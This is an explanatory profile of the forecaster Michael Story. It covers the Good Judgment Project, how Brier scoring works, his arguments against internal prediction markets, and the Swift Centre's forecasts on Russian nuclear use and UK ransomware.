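# Michael Story: from Good Judgment superforecaster to the Swift Centre

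## Who is Michael Story, and how did he become a superforecaster?

Michael Story is a British forecaster who founded the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting in 2022. The London organisation produces probability forecasts for decision makers. The podcast interview *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts* introduced him as the centre's director in late 2023. He began forecasting as a volunteer in the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. He was later a managing director at Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project.

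The Good Judgment Project originally used "superforecaster" to mean someone whose accuracy over a season was in the top 2% of its volunteers. Good Judgment, which now holds the word as a trademark, describes Story as a superforecaster.

### The tournament

US intelligence agencies missed the warning signs of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In the reorganisation that followed, the government created the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research with large potential benefits. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, by 2010 IARPA was running classified prediction markets, where intelligence staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so that the price worked as a probability. In 2011 it opened a public forecasting tournament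 called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE).

IARPA wrote the questions and scored the forecasts. Five research programmes competed, each recruiting its own forecasters and choosing how to combine their answers. The questions had definite end dates and answers. Forecasters predicted, for instance, whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014 and where the price of Brent crude would go. The tournament ran for four seasons, until 2015. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) counts 498 closed questions in the Good Judgment Project's data.

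Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the project with Barbara Mellers, had already spent two decades on the subject. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked 284 experts for predictions in their own fields and found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of predictions at about 29,000, while Story has given it as 82,000. The larger figure probably counts the probability for each answer separately, since the questions typically offered three possible answers.

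Tetlock and his colleagues also noted that the study measured how experts usually perform and gave them little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. The IARPA tournament tested how good forecasts could get if somebody really tried. According to Story, the project learned from the earlier work that it should reward accuracy, help people catch their biases, and keep track records so that the better forecasters count for more.

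### Story's entry

Nearly everything public about how Story joined comes from *Inside the Superforecasters*, a 2015 Q&A in Quillette published under his own byline. Four years earlier, he recalled, he received an email headed "Philip Tetlock requests your help". The email was a request for people to experiment with ways of improving their forecasts and help predict events that mattered for national security. It reached him because the university teams had approached blogs and asked friends and colleagues to pass it along.

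The piece describes him as a university student and gives an undergraduate degree as the only formal entry requirement. That would make him a postgraduate, though he does not say so or name his university or subject. He was an atypical recruit. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that 74% of the volunteers were US citizens and that their average age was forty. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports 3,000 to 4,000 volunteers in each of the first two years. Mellers told the magazine that the project won partly because it recruited more people than the other teams.

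Story answered around 100 questions a year on matters such as Russian troop movements, North Korean missile tests and the spread of diseases. In return he received $250 in Amazon vouchers. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports a payment of $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, so the rate may have changed between seasons. Neither payment depended on accuracy. Accurate forecasters gained status instead, through leaderboards that showed the 20 best scores.

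### How the tournament kept score

The score was the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, its simple version is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores 0.64.

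The tournament used Brier's original, two-sided version, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. On that scale the successful 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. The difference matters when comparing published figures because the literature mixes the two. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines the two-sided score in words, but its worked example, a 60% forecast for the outcome that occurs, gives the simple score of 0.16 instead of the two-sided 0.32.

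The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected simple score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is zero only when q equals p, so the best strategy is to report exactly what one believes. But the tournament averaged scores over all the days a question stayed open, which weakens this guarantee a little. When a question would close early if the event happened, forecasters had some incentive to report probabilities slightly higher than they believed.

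A good score also requires calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but calibration is not enough. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, would score 0.32 on the two-sided scale, roughly the middle of the field. Someone who always says 93%, and is right 93% of the time, would score 0.13, close to the best. A skilled forecaster therefore moves as close to 0 or 100% as the evidence allows.

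### The top 2%

At the end of each season, the project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and placed them together in elite teams for the next. The second season had five such teams of 12 people. Story therefore cannot have become a superforecaster before the first season ended, but the year he did is not on record.

Experts whom the project consulted disagreed about whether the idea would work. Some expected the chosen forecasters to have been lucky and to fall back towards the average. Tetlock and colleagues found that the group did not regress from one year to the next, but not every individual stayed in it. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, says about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year.

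Story concluded from this in 2015 that forecasting is a skill separate from knowledge of a subject, and that an amateur with a good record will generally beat an expert without one. The first claim is too strong. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues reported that better forecasters knew more about politics and scored higher on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness, and that the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. The second claim depends on comparisons with experts that hardly anyone has made. Superforecasters were nonetheless the standard for accuracy on questions of this kind for years, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat them.

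### Story's four margins

In the Quillette piece, Story wrote that the superforecasters beat the project's main sample by 65%, the algorithms of rival teams by 35 to 60%, open prediction markets by 20 to 35%, and professional intelligence analysts by 30%. In this literature, "better by 30%" seems to mean a Brier score 30% lower. Some of these four claims have held up better than others.

The soundest claim is the Good Judgment Project's lead over rival teams. Tetlock and colleagues put that lead at 40% for the project's best algorithm, while Tetlock's book gives 30 to 70%. The comparison covers two seasons because, according to Good Judgment, IARPA then ended the competition and kept on only the Good Judgment Project.

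The 65% figure seems right only if superforecasters are compared with a weaker group than the one Story named. The project's best algorithm beat the control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The main sample also included people with training and teammates. In the 2019 chapter, the mean score is 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters, which puts superforecasters about 51% ahead of untrained individuals and 32% ahead of trained teams. For pooled forecasts, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, a lead of 25%. Pooling helps regular forecasters more because their forecasts contain more random error to cancel out.

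Story slightly overstated how well superforecasters did against prediction markets. According to Tetlock's book, teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. Those markets also had few traders, which made them a weak test.

The fourth figure has caused the most trouble. Story attributed it to unconfirmed leaks from the intelligence community, and was more careful in doing so than much of the later coverage. In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported the leaked claim that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Mellers and colleagues repeated the claim in 2019 without describing it as unconfirmed, citing a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his co-authors.

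Goldstein's study found that, over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence community's internal prediction market. But that method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, called the 30% claim a common misconception. It argued that much of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined. The project's algorithm weighted people by their track record, among other things, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%, while the analysts had only a thinly traded market. When the project's volunteers used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

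The reviewers themselves first described Goldstein's result as a win for superforecasters, then corrected this after readers objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment Inc., have since confirmed that there are no data directly comparing superforecasters with the analysts, and conceded that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. They do not know what Ignatius saw. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he can hardly have seen the finished result.

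A commenter on the Arb review raised a further problem. Analysts specialise, and outsiders don't know whether those trading in the internal market kept to their own subjects. A specialist on the Horn of Africa who bets on the rouble is not giving an expert opinion. The evidence still supports the claim that a large pool of volunteers, whose forecasts were well weighted and combined, beat a small market of professionals who had secret information, but that is narrower than the claim Story passed on.

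### A rule for Russia

Story told the 2023 podcast that when his fellow forecasters put a probability on Russia doing something assertive or aggressive, he would take their number and "just up that by 10%". He thought their analysis was otherwise good but consistently underrated Russia's willingness to act aggressively. Adjusting their figure saved him from working through each question from scratch.

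The rule addresses an error that pooling cannot remove. Averaging many forecasts cancels mistakes in different directions, but if everyone is ten points too low, so is the average. The project's algorithm could even make this error worse. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give the example of a pooled forecast of 30% that the algorithm pushes down to 10% when the right answer is 40%. They also found that more than half of the accuracy gained from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing random scatter, though they had expected the main benefit to be less bias. A forecaster who could spot a bias shared by the whole group could still improve the group's forecast.

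If Story's 10% means ten percentage points, which he does not specify, the formula above implies that correcting a shared error of that size improves the score by (0.1)² = 0.01 per question on the simple scale. That is nearly a quarter of the gap between trained teams and superforecasters in the 2019 figures, if those also use the simple scale, as they appear to. But the correction helps only while the group is more than five points too low, and if the group is right, it worsens the score by the same 0.01. Story said that the rule had worked out well for him, and that the advantage had since gone because everybody now sees Russia as more assertive. There are no published figures to check either statement against.

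Story has no public forecasting score. He gives no Brier score or ranking in the Quillette piece or the podcast excerpts, and Good Judgment's page lists only his titles. Some of his peers are better documented. For example, Tetlock's book reports that Doug Lorch, the best forecaster of the second season, scored 0.14. The project's forecasts are open to researchers on Harvard's Dataverse, as *Compromising improves forecasting* notes, but no published analysis identifies Story's. His superforecaster title implies that he finished in the top 2% in at least one season, but how many times he did so, and by what margin, is not public.

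## What did he do before the Swift Centre, and why did he come to doubt that forecasts were being used?

By 2016 Story was trying to make a business out of forecasting. City AM's *Superforecasting*, a newspaper feature on the British superforecasters, described him as a policy researcher who had set up a company called Brier Consulting a year earlier and was running workshops in London to teach forecasting. The article is undated, but it reports that the superforecasters gave Leave an 11% chance of winning the Brexit referendum, so it must predate the vote in June 2016. Brier Consulting therefore started in about 2015.

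According to the article, he became a superforecaster about a year after he started forecasting. The project began in 2011, so he earned the title in 2012 at the earliest. When the article appeared, he was one of only six superforecasters living in the UK.

Story told City AM that people who forecast well in one area tend to do so in most, and that he expected demand from business and politics to grow. As an example of his work, he chose a question about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a rebel militia had taken Goma. Other forecasters gave a 90% chance that the president would attack the rebels. Story, who had started reading about the conflict only weeks before, predicted peace talks and, by his own account, was right. The article does not mention anyone who acted differently because of his forecast.

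### Good Judgment Inc.

Story's post as managing director is poorly documented. Good Judgment gives him the title on a page advertising a podcast he appeared on, but the page omits the podcast's name, date and subject. The podcast may be an earlier interview with Robert de Neufville, the host of the 2023 podcast, who mentions having recorded one with Story years before, but nothing confirms this.

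There is no public record of when Story was managing director or what his duties were. City AM does not mention the post, so he probably took it up after early 2016. The Swift Centre's "About us" page says he also worked on forecasting, psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits) and risk for hedge funds and consultancies. Story founded the centre, so this is not an independent account, and the information that he was managing director also comes from his employer.

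### The thread of January 2022

In a Twitter thread on 17 January 2022, which *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts* later reproduced in part, Story wrote that after years of forecasting and more than 1,000 answered questions, he struggled to name one that had made somebody change their plans and left them clearly better off. He thought this was because most of the field's backers cared more about telling good forecasters from bad ones, or comparing methods, than about reading the forecasts. He did not say whose questions he was counting, but the Good Judgment Project had only about 500, so he must have included questions from outside its tournament.

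Even an accurate forecast fails Story's test if it leaves a plan unchanged. There is a good economic reason for this test. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, defines the value of information as the difference between the value of the decision made with it and the value of the decision made without it.

Suppose a firm can pay £100,000 to insure against a £1 million loss. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%. If the managers believe the chance is 30% and a better forecast is 20%, they buy the insurance either way, so the forecast is worth nothing to them. If the forecast is 5%, they can skip the insurance and accept an expected loss of £50,000 instead of paying £100,000, so the forecast is worth £50,000. The Brier score would improve in both cases.

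In the 2023 interview, Story said researchers had learned how to choose forecasters, train them, put them in teams and combine their answers, which all helps with a fixed list of questions. But decision makers seldom have such a list, and may have only a vague worry about some country. He said forecasters who don't know what options these people are weighing are firing their probabilities "out into the void". He did not think the earlier work had been wasted, since the field had to do its basic research first.

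### Five reasons against running a tournament in-house

Story set out the fullest version of his argument in a Substack essay, *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. The essay is undated, but a reader's comment on it links to a tweet from 7 December 2022, so it probably appeared around then. Leaders keen to start a tournament or market inside their organisation often asked his advice, and he nearly always told them not to.

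His main complaint is that the contest pulls the questions away from what the organisation wants to know. Players want a fair game, which requires simple questions with watertight resolution criteria. He gives the example of whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. The organisation wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea, or what to do about it. He argues that these two kinds of question overlap only a little, and that keeping the players happy means asking more of the first kind.

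Yagudin and colleagues show how quickly this happens even with a seemingly simple question, such as who will control the US Senate. If the seats split 50–50, the vice-president breaks ties. Some independents sit with the Democrats, and some Democrats vote against their party. Defining control as more than half the seats gives the players a clear question, but it may not be what the reader meant by control.

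Several precise questions can cover more of a topic than one. *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions* (Gossett, 2020) describes how superforecasters broke the course of Covid-19 in the United States into several questions, each of which could sound morbid and trivial by itself. Story's remedy at the Swift Centre also uses several sub-questions on one topic. His objection therefore applies most strongly to isolated questions, and to contests in which nobody has the job of fitting the answers together.

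Splitting up a topic does not help if nobody has thought of the topic. Somebody must suspect a problem before they can write a question about it, so a system that only answers questions cannot warn of problems nobody suspects. Story considers this a serious loss because the most valuable forecast is often a warning about a risk the decision maker had missed.

He also argues that tournaments mostly produce information about their participants, such as who is well calibrated, who works better in a team and who changes their mind sensibly. In the essay, he describes the Good Judgment Project, of which he says he is very proud, as a study of people. Its main discovery was that consistently accurate forecasters exist, and he had never heard anyone cite its forecasts except in anecdotes about the forecasters. The project's papers fit that description, since they mostly compare training, teams and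 ways of pooling answers.

An organisation also has to pay for a forecasting platform, someone to keep people interested, prizes or a way to fund the market, and the many hours it takes to write and check questions. Story puts the minimum cost at six figures, without naming a currency or showing a budget. At that price, a project would have to change at least two decisions like the insurance one to pay for itself.

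Outside estimates make his figure plausible for a large scheme but too high as a minimum. Yagudin and colleagues imagine 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, who each spend one to four hours on a market. That comes to between $1,000 and $40,000 in wages. For Google's internal markets, they guessed a total wage cost of $1.5 million, within a range of $50,000 to $15 million. They thought a tournament on the public forecasting site Metaculus would cost only $1,000 to $5,000.

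Finally, most people do not enjoy forecasting. The public sites share many of the same users, so the pool of enthusiasts is smaller than it looks. A firm with 100,000 employees can find enough forecasters, Story writes, because it needs only the 100 or so who are most interested, or one in a thousand. A firm with 500 employees would need one in five.

In the interview he added that people who have run corporate markets nearly always report that employees will trade for fun, but that markets on whether a deal will close or how the next quarter will look get almost no trading.

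"Dead" is too strong as a general rule. Yagudin and colleagues cite a market at Siemens that correctly predicted that the firm would miss a software deadline, although its planning tools suggested that it could be met. At Hewlett-Packard, a market forecast printer sales better than the company's own process did. Both firms cared about the answers, and both markets worked with between 20 and 60 traders. But the firms subsidized the trading by giving traders a starting portfolio or matching their deposits. Story says that market forecasts only look free, because traders are not there to produce information for the firm and somebody has to give them a reason to trade.

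### When he would still use one

Story accepts two uses for tournaments and markets. One is for subjects where people have strong reasons to lie, or are so emotional that they are honestly wrong. Penalizing errors discourages the liars from the start and gradually weeds out those who are honestly wrong. His example is disease outbreaks, when the public is frightened, institutions are protecting themselves and politics limits what people can say. Getting people to state their real views may then justify putting up with some poorly chosen questions.

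The other is to find talent. Story recalls that during the pandemic his superforecaster friends worked out many useful things early. While British politicians were telling journalists that the health minister was deluded to expect a vaccine soon, the superforecaster Jonathon Kitson was saying that one would arrive shortly and that people should plan for it. Most of these insights appeared on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings, and few came from the official forecasting platforms. Story compares tournaments to medieval jousting and the ancient Olympics, which identified good fighters but didn't show how to fight a real battle.

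The pandemic example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Story picked it after the event and does not say what the same friends got wrong. The formal forecasts, which were public, also did well on a precise and very important question. According to The Penn Gazette, the midpoint of Good Judgment's forecasts on 17 March 2020 implied about 2.5 million deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021. That was about 11% below the recorded total of 2,818,245. When they made the forecast, the forecasters could find no other public forecasts to compare it with.

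### Bad questions or bad listeners?

The Covid forecast suggests a different reason that forecasts go unused, which is that even good forecasts may not be believed. Murray, of Good Judgment, told the Gazette that the government would have prepared for something much bigger if it had believed the numbers.

Story's essay opens with a recent paper that gave three main reasons why big intelligence organisations had not adopted prediction markets and similar systems: bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the systems can be. He agreed that all three exist but thought that forecasters stressed them because they found them flattering. He pointed to organisations that had tried forecasting and given it up. They had spent time and money on it, so they could hardly be hostile to the whole idea, but they still found it inadequate.

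But one enthusiast can start a market in an organisation where most managers dislike it. Yagudin and colleagues report that Google's markets stopped after their main advocates left, and that Hewlett-Packard's seem to have ended when its collaboration with Caltech academics did. The markets may not have been useful enough for anyone else to keep them, or they may have threatened people and had nobody left to defend them. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, favours the second explanation. He argues, for example, that managers who volunteer to run a hiring committee often want to pick someone who helps their own faction, and a market on which candidate would be best for the company would get in the way.

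The three reviewers disagreed about this. They wrote their report in October 2021 for Upstart, an AI lending company that was considering an internal market. Sempere leaned towards an explanation like Story's. He noted that companies readily buy software that forecasts sales or supply chains, which suggests that they don't mind accurate predictions as such, and argued that if markets were as good as advertised, they would have spread after the first trials. Yagudin replied that many good management techniques spread slowly or not at all, and worried more about the effect on morale. Lifland was unsure whether the markets' benefits had been too small to justify running them or whether managers had neglected them because the markets undermined their standing.

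The reviewers nevertheless advised Upstart against a company-wide market, though they wrote that they were much more confident that such markets fail to catch on than about the reason. Story published similar advice a year later. But both had an interest in giving it. The reviewers belonged to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that they listed among the alternatives a company could hire, and Story had just founded an organisation that sold a similar service. He acknowledged his interest by heading his paragraph on the Swift Centre "Talking my own book", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns.

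Some institutions did use superforecasts during his years in the field. Goldman Sachs economists, for example, used them in a November 2020 analysis of vaccines and the economy. It is not public whether anyone at the bank or among its clients acted differently as a result, which is what Story had found so hard to document.

### The boom in prediction markets

In the interview, Story concluded that prediction markets were scarce because of running costs and low demand, not because of the law, which American advocates often blamed. He pointed to Britain, where such markets are legal. Betfair Exchange, one of the country's biggest gambling sites, offers markets on many unusual subjects, but hardly anyone trades in them. Big political events are an exception. Yagudin and colleagues found that trading on US presidential elections at Betfair had been growing by about 35% a year.

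His argument about demand has held up poorly in the United States. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes 2026 as the year prediction markets went from a semi-legal, obscure hobby to an industry worth billions of dollars. The law seems to have mattered a good deal there. Yet much of the trading is on sport, which fits Story's other claim, that people trade for fun rather than to inform anybody. Markets on basketball results don't help a company that wants to know whether its merger will go through.

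AI has weakened his objection about cost more directly. Alexander asked an AI forecaster about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and didn't require prizes or enthusiastic colleagues. The AI forecaster gave 7%, close to a rival system's 8.8% and a human superforecaster's 5–10%.

The same test shows that Story's first objection still applies. Alexander wanted to know whether the project would succeed, but had to ask the more precise question of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The AI put the chance at only 7%, partly because the country does not routinely count colds, so a real fall might be hard to prove.

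Story's test, that a forecast should be worth more than it costs to produce, has also become an issue for donors. In 2026 a critic within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, argued that its donors should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, without clear evidence that it improved decisions. The critic also complained, much as Story had, that forecasters start with a tool and then look for a problem to use it on.

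The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, replied that its research had informed some very important decisions but that many of the details were confidential. The institute shares its case studies mainly with its funders. It pointed the public to citations of its work and a few examples. Another participant objected that somebody still has to show that a policy was better because a forecast had informed it.

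## How was the Swift Centre founded, and how does it make forecasts?

The Swift Centre, Story's alternative to in-house tournaments, was already running when he published his essay against them. It was reportedly incorporated in London on 25 March 2022, about two months after his Twitter thread. The centre's "About us" page lists only Story as its founder, and outsiders who described the centre that summer named no founder, so there is no good reason to call him a co-founder.

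The centre's first stated purpose was broader than serving decision makers. The Astral Codex Ten wiki's *Swift Centre For Applied Forecasting* preserves a July 2022 passage from the blog, which quotes the centre's plan to publish forecasts from superforecasters and financial professionals, "collated and explained to help you navigate the world". An early entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, adds that the centre would forecast trends from the statistics site Our World in Data and subjects of interest to longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. Neither description mentions a client. Story had complained in January about forecasts that nobody acted on, but his centre started by publishing forecasts for general readers.

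### The money

The Swift Centre's start-up money came from the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the foundation attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund launched publicly in late February 2022 and by July had given the centre $2 million, a figure that the EA Forum entry takes from the fund's own list of grants. The fund also let selected outsiders, known as regrantors, give away some of its money, and Astral Codex Ten guessed that one of them had chosen the Swift Centre.

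FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund could not pay what it still owed its grantees, and lawyers for the bankrupt company might try to claw back what it had already paid. There is no public account of how much of the $2 million the centre had received by then, or whether it returned any. A later forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, suggested that grantees no longer had to fear clawback suits. But the centre is in London, and one commenter thought that recipients outside the United States might still face claims under their own countries' laws.

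The centre survived and found another backer. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $200,000 for a series of forecasting workshops with UK policymakers and a public report on them. It also paid for a forecasting project on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products). Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre alternative protein forecasting* lists that contract at $115,200 and labels it "experimental", meaning it had received less vetting than usual.

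The protein contract is smaller but closer to what Story had in mind, because Open Philanthropy funds work on alternatives to animal products and could use the forecasts to decide what to fund. A donor paid for the policymakers' workshops, so the policymakers did not have to show that they wanted forecasts enough to pay for them. The two awards total $315,200, less than a sixth of what the Future Fund had promised.

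### From a broad worry to a set of numbers

The centre starts with a topic, which can be as vague as the worries Story attributes to decision makers. One of its first public forecasts, in July 2022, was about where the war in Ukraine was heading. *Will Putin use WMDs* (2022), an article in the British online magazine UnHerd, split this into questions about whether the war would escalate to chemical or biological weapons, attacks would spread beyond Ukraine, and the two sides might reach a ceasefire. The panel had fifteen forecasters.

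The Swift Centre's forecasters help think of the right sub-questions. For *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, published in late October 2022, the centre asked them which important events might follow a nuclear strike, then refined their suggestions into 14 questions. This partly answers Story's objection about unsuspected problems, because the forecasters can raise some themselves, though only within the topic.

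Each forecaster then gives a probability, or an estimate with a range if the question is about a quantity, and writes down their reasons. The centre combines the numbers and usually publishes the spread of answers along with the combined figure. It also quotes the forecasters' reasons without naming them, so readers who doubt a forecast can see which assumptions they disagree with.

Many of the sub-questions are conditional: if this happens, how likely is that? They let the centre connect its questions, where a tournament would usually leave them as a list. The link between a conditional forecast and an ordinary one is

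P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B)

so a panel that has given the overall chance of A, the chance of B, and the chance of A if B happens has also committed itself to a chance of A if B does not happen. The difference between the two conditional figures is a measure of how much B matters.

Finally, the centre presents its forecasts. It published them for the public in articles. By the end of October 2022 it was also inviting commissions and offering to run workshops inside organisations, where decision-makers could question the forecasts and ask for others.

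### The nuclear forecasts

The centre made its best-known forecast when Russia was drafting hundreds of thousands of men for its war in Ukraine. Ukraine had retaken much of the ground it had lost that year, and Vladimir Putin had talked about using nuclear weapons. The centre asked its panel whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in Europe as an act of hostility before 30 April 2023. The median answer was 9% (the Astral Codex Ten wiki's *Swift Centre* gives 9.1%), and individual answers ranged from 5% to 20%. If the danger stayed at that level, the chance of getting through a decade without such a detonation would be less than 20%.

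UnHerd (2022) republished the forecast on 17 October and converted the 9% into a 1.3% risk for any 30-day period. The panel then estimated how likely various events were, and how likely a detonation would be in the 30 days after each one.

| Event | Chance of the event | Chance of a detonation in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine retakes Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 3.3% |
| Ukraine retakes Melitopol | 48% | 5.1% |
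| Ukraine retakes Chaplynka, near Crimea | 44% | 5.5% |
| Russia loses all of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions | 31% | 3.2% |
| Ukraine retakes Mariupol | 21% | 1.6% |
| Russia loses all of Donetsk and Luhansk regions | 18% | 1.2% |
| Putin leaves office | 10.5% | 2% |

The forecasters put the monthly risk at about four times its normal level if Russia lost Chaplynka, but at its normal level if Russia lost Donetsk and Luhansk, a much heavier loss. These conditional forecasts are not claims about cause. The forecasters thought that if Russia was ever going to use a nuclear weapon, it would do so before its defeat was complete. If Ukraine had retaken all of Donetsk and Luhansk and Russia had still not used one, that would be evidence that it was not going to. An embassy deciding when to move its staff out of Kyiv could use the table to see which events to watch for most closely, and these would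 not be the most dramatic ones.

Two weeks before the UnHerd article, Samotsvety (2022), the forecasting group whose members had advised Upstart, published a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and a 16% chance within a year. The Swift Centre's question covered a hostile nuclear detonation by anyone, anywhere in Europe, over about seven months. If Samotsvety's remaining risk is spread evenly over the eleven months after the first, its forecast comes to about 11% for seven months. The two groups therefore roughly agreed, though Samotsvety gave a slightly higher probability to a narrower event.

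Despite that agreement, individual forecasters disagreed widely. Samotsvety had only seven forecasters, and their answers for the first month ranged from 0.1% to 27%. One of them was wary of going too low because superforecasters had underestimated Putin's appetite for risk before the invasion. Story says he used his rule about Russia to correct for the same bias. On 19 October Samotsvety added a note that its estimates now seemed out of date, and pointed readers to the forecasts of the "Swift Institute".

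Three weeks after its first forecast, the Swift Centre asked its panel the same question again, and the panel's forecast fell to 4%. The shorter time left explains only about one percentage point of the drop. The main reason was that Russia had stepped up its conventional war, with new troops and a wave of strikes on Ukraine's power supply. One forecaster asked whether this looked like a man who had run out of conventional options. Several also thought an order to use a nuclear weapon might not be obeyed.

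In the same update, the panel forecast what would happen after a detonation. It gave a 58% chance that a NATO country would enter Ukraine or its airspace to fight within 90 days of a detonation, compared with 0.6% in any 90 days without one. It put the chance of Putin leaving office at 44%, compared with 4.2% without a detonation, and the chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia at 11%. It also gave a 5% chance that a detonation would be followed by a nuclear war killing at least a million people. Multiplying that by the 4.3% chance of a first detonation gives about a 0.2% chance, or one in 500, that both would happen.

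These are the forecasts a government would most want, and also the least certain. One forecaster put the chance that NATO forces would enter Ukraine at 90%, and another put it at 1%. People that far apart expect NATO to behave differently, and the combined figure of 58% matches neither view. Their written reasons are probably more useful here than the number. Some believed the threats made by American and European officials, while others thought the threats might be meant only to deter.

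Nobody detonated a nuclear weapon, which is about equally consistent with the forecasts of 9%, 4% and 16%. Without a detonation, nobody can score the 14 forecasts about the aftermath. The forecasts about the ground war were less accurate. Ukraine had not retaken any of the four cities by the deadline of 1 April 2023, though the panel had given it a 71% chance of retaking Sievierodonetsk.

### The ransomware forecast

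In April 2025 the centre applied the same method to a more routine problem, ransomware, which is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data to extort payment. The main question in the Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* was how many attacks organisations would report to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in the year to the end of August 2025. Three other questions covered a possible cause (progress in AI), a related event (a long outage in critical infrastructure) and a consequence (the average ransom paid).

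The panel's central estimate was 341 attacks, with an 80% chance of a total between 276 and 431. There had been 297 and 317 attacks in the two previous years. Growth at the same rate as the year before would give 338, so the central estimate added almost nothing to extrapolating the trend. The panel did add a range and its reasons for thinking that a surprise was more likely to be upwards than downwards.

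The centre measured AI progress with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The best model on the leaderboard had solved nine of them (22.5%) without human guidance. The panel gave a 39% chance that a model would solve at least 12 (30%) before 30 August, and expected 353 attacks if one did.

The centre did not publish a figure for the other case, but the formula above supplies it if the central estimates are treated as averages:

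341 = 0.39 × 353 + 0.61 × x, so x ≈ 333

The panel therefore expected about 20 more attacks if AI passed the mark than if it didn't. That is a difference of 6%, or fewer than two attacks a month across the whole country, and it is tiny compared with the 155-attack range. A head of security who would pay for better defences at 353 attacks would also pay for them at 333, so by Story's own test, news about Cybench was worth almost nothing to that person.

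The forecasters named AI as the most likely cause of a large increase in hacking. But two-thirds of the reporting year had already gone, and a model that passed the mark in late August would have had no time to affect the count. The leaderboard was also updated irregularly. One forecaster was 95% sure that capable enough models would exist by the deadline, but gave the question as written only a 45% chance. Another said the condition mostly measured how keen the Cybench team was to update its website.

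Story had described this problem in tournaments, and it also appears here in his own centre's work. The reader wants to know whether better AI will bring more attacks, but the forecasters had to answer a question about a leaderboard, because a leaderboard can show whether a forecast was right. A two-year horizon, with the condition falling in the first year, would have come closer to answering the reader's question.

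The infrastructure question had a similar problem, because nobody knew exactly which organisations counted as critical infrastructure, or where the length of an outage would be reported. The panel gave a 13% chance of an attack that would bring down critical national infrastructure for a week or more before the end of August. One forecaster counted four earlier attacks that would qualify, or about one every two years, and arrived at 17% for the remaining four months. Another counted six and got 22.8%. Others gave much lower figures because seven days is a very long outage.

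In the same week that the centre gathered its forecasts, the retailer Marks & Spencer disclosed a cyberattack that stopped its online orders for more than six weeks. Food is one of the 13 sectors the government classes as critical, but the forecasters had been unable to settle whether a shop's website counts. The centre most strongly recommended clearer public reporting of attacks, which is the part of the exercise an official could most easily have acted on.

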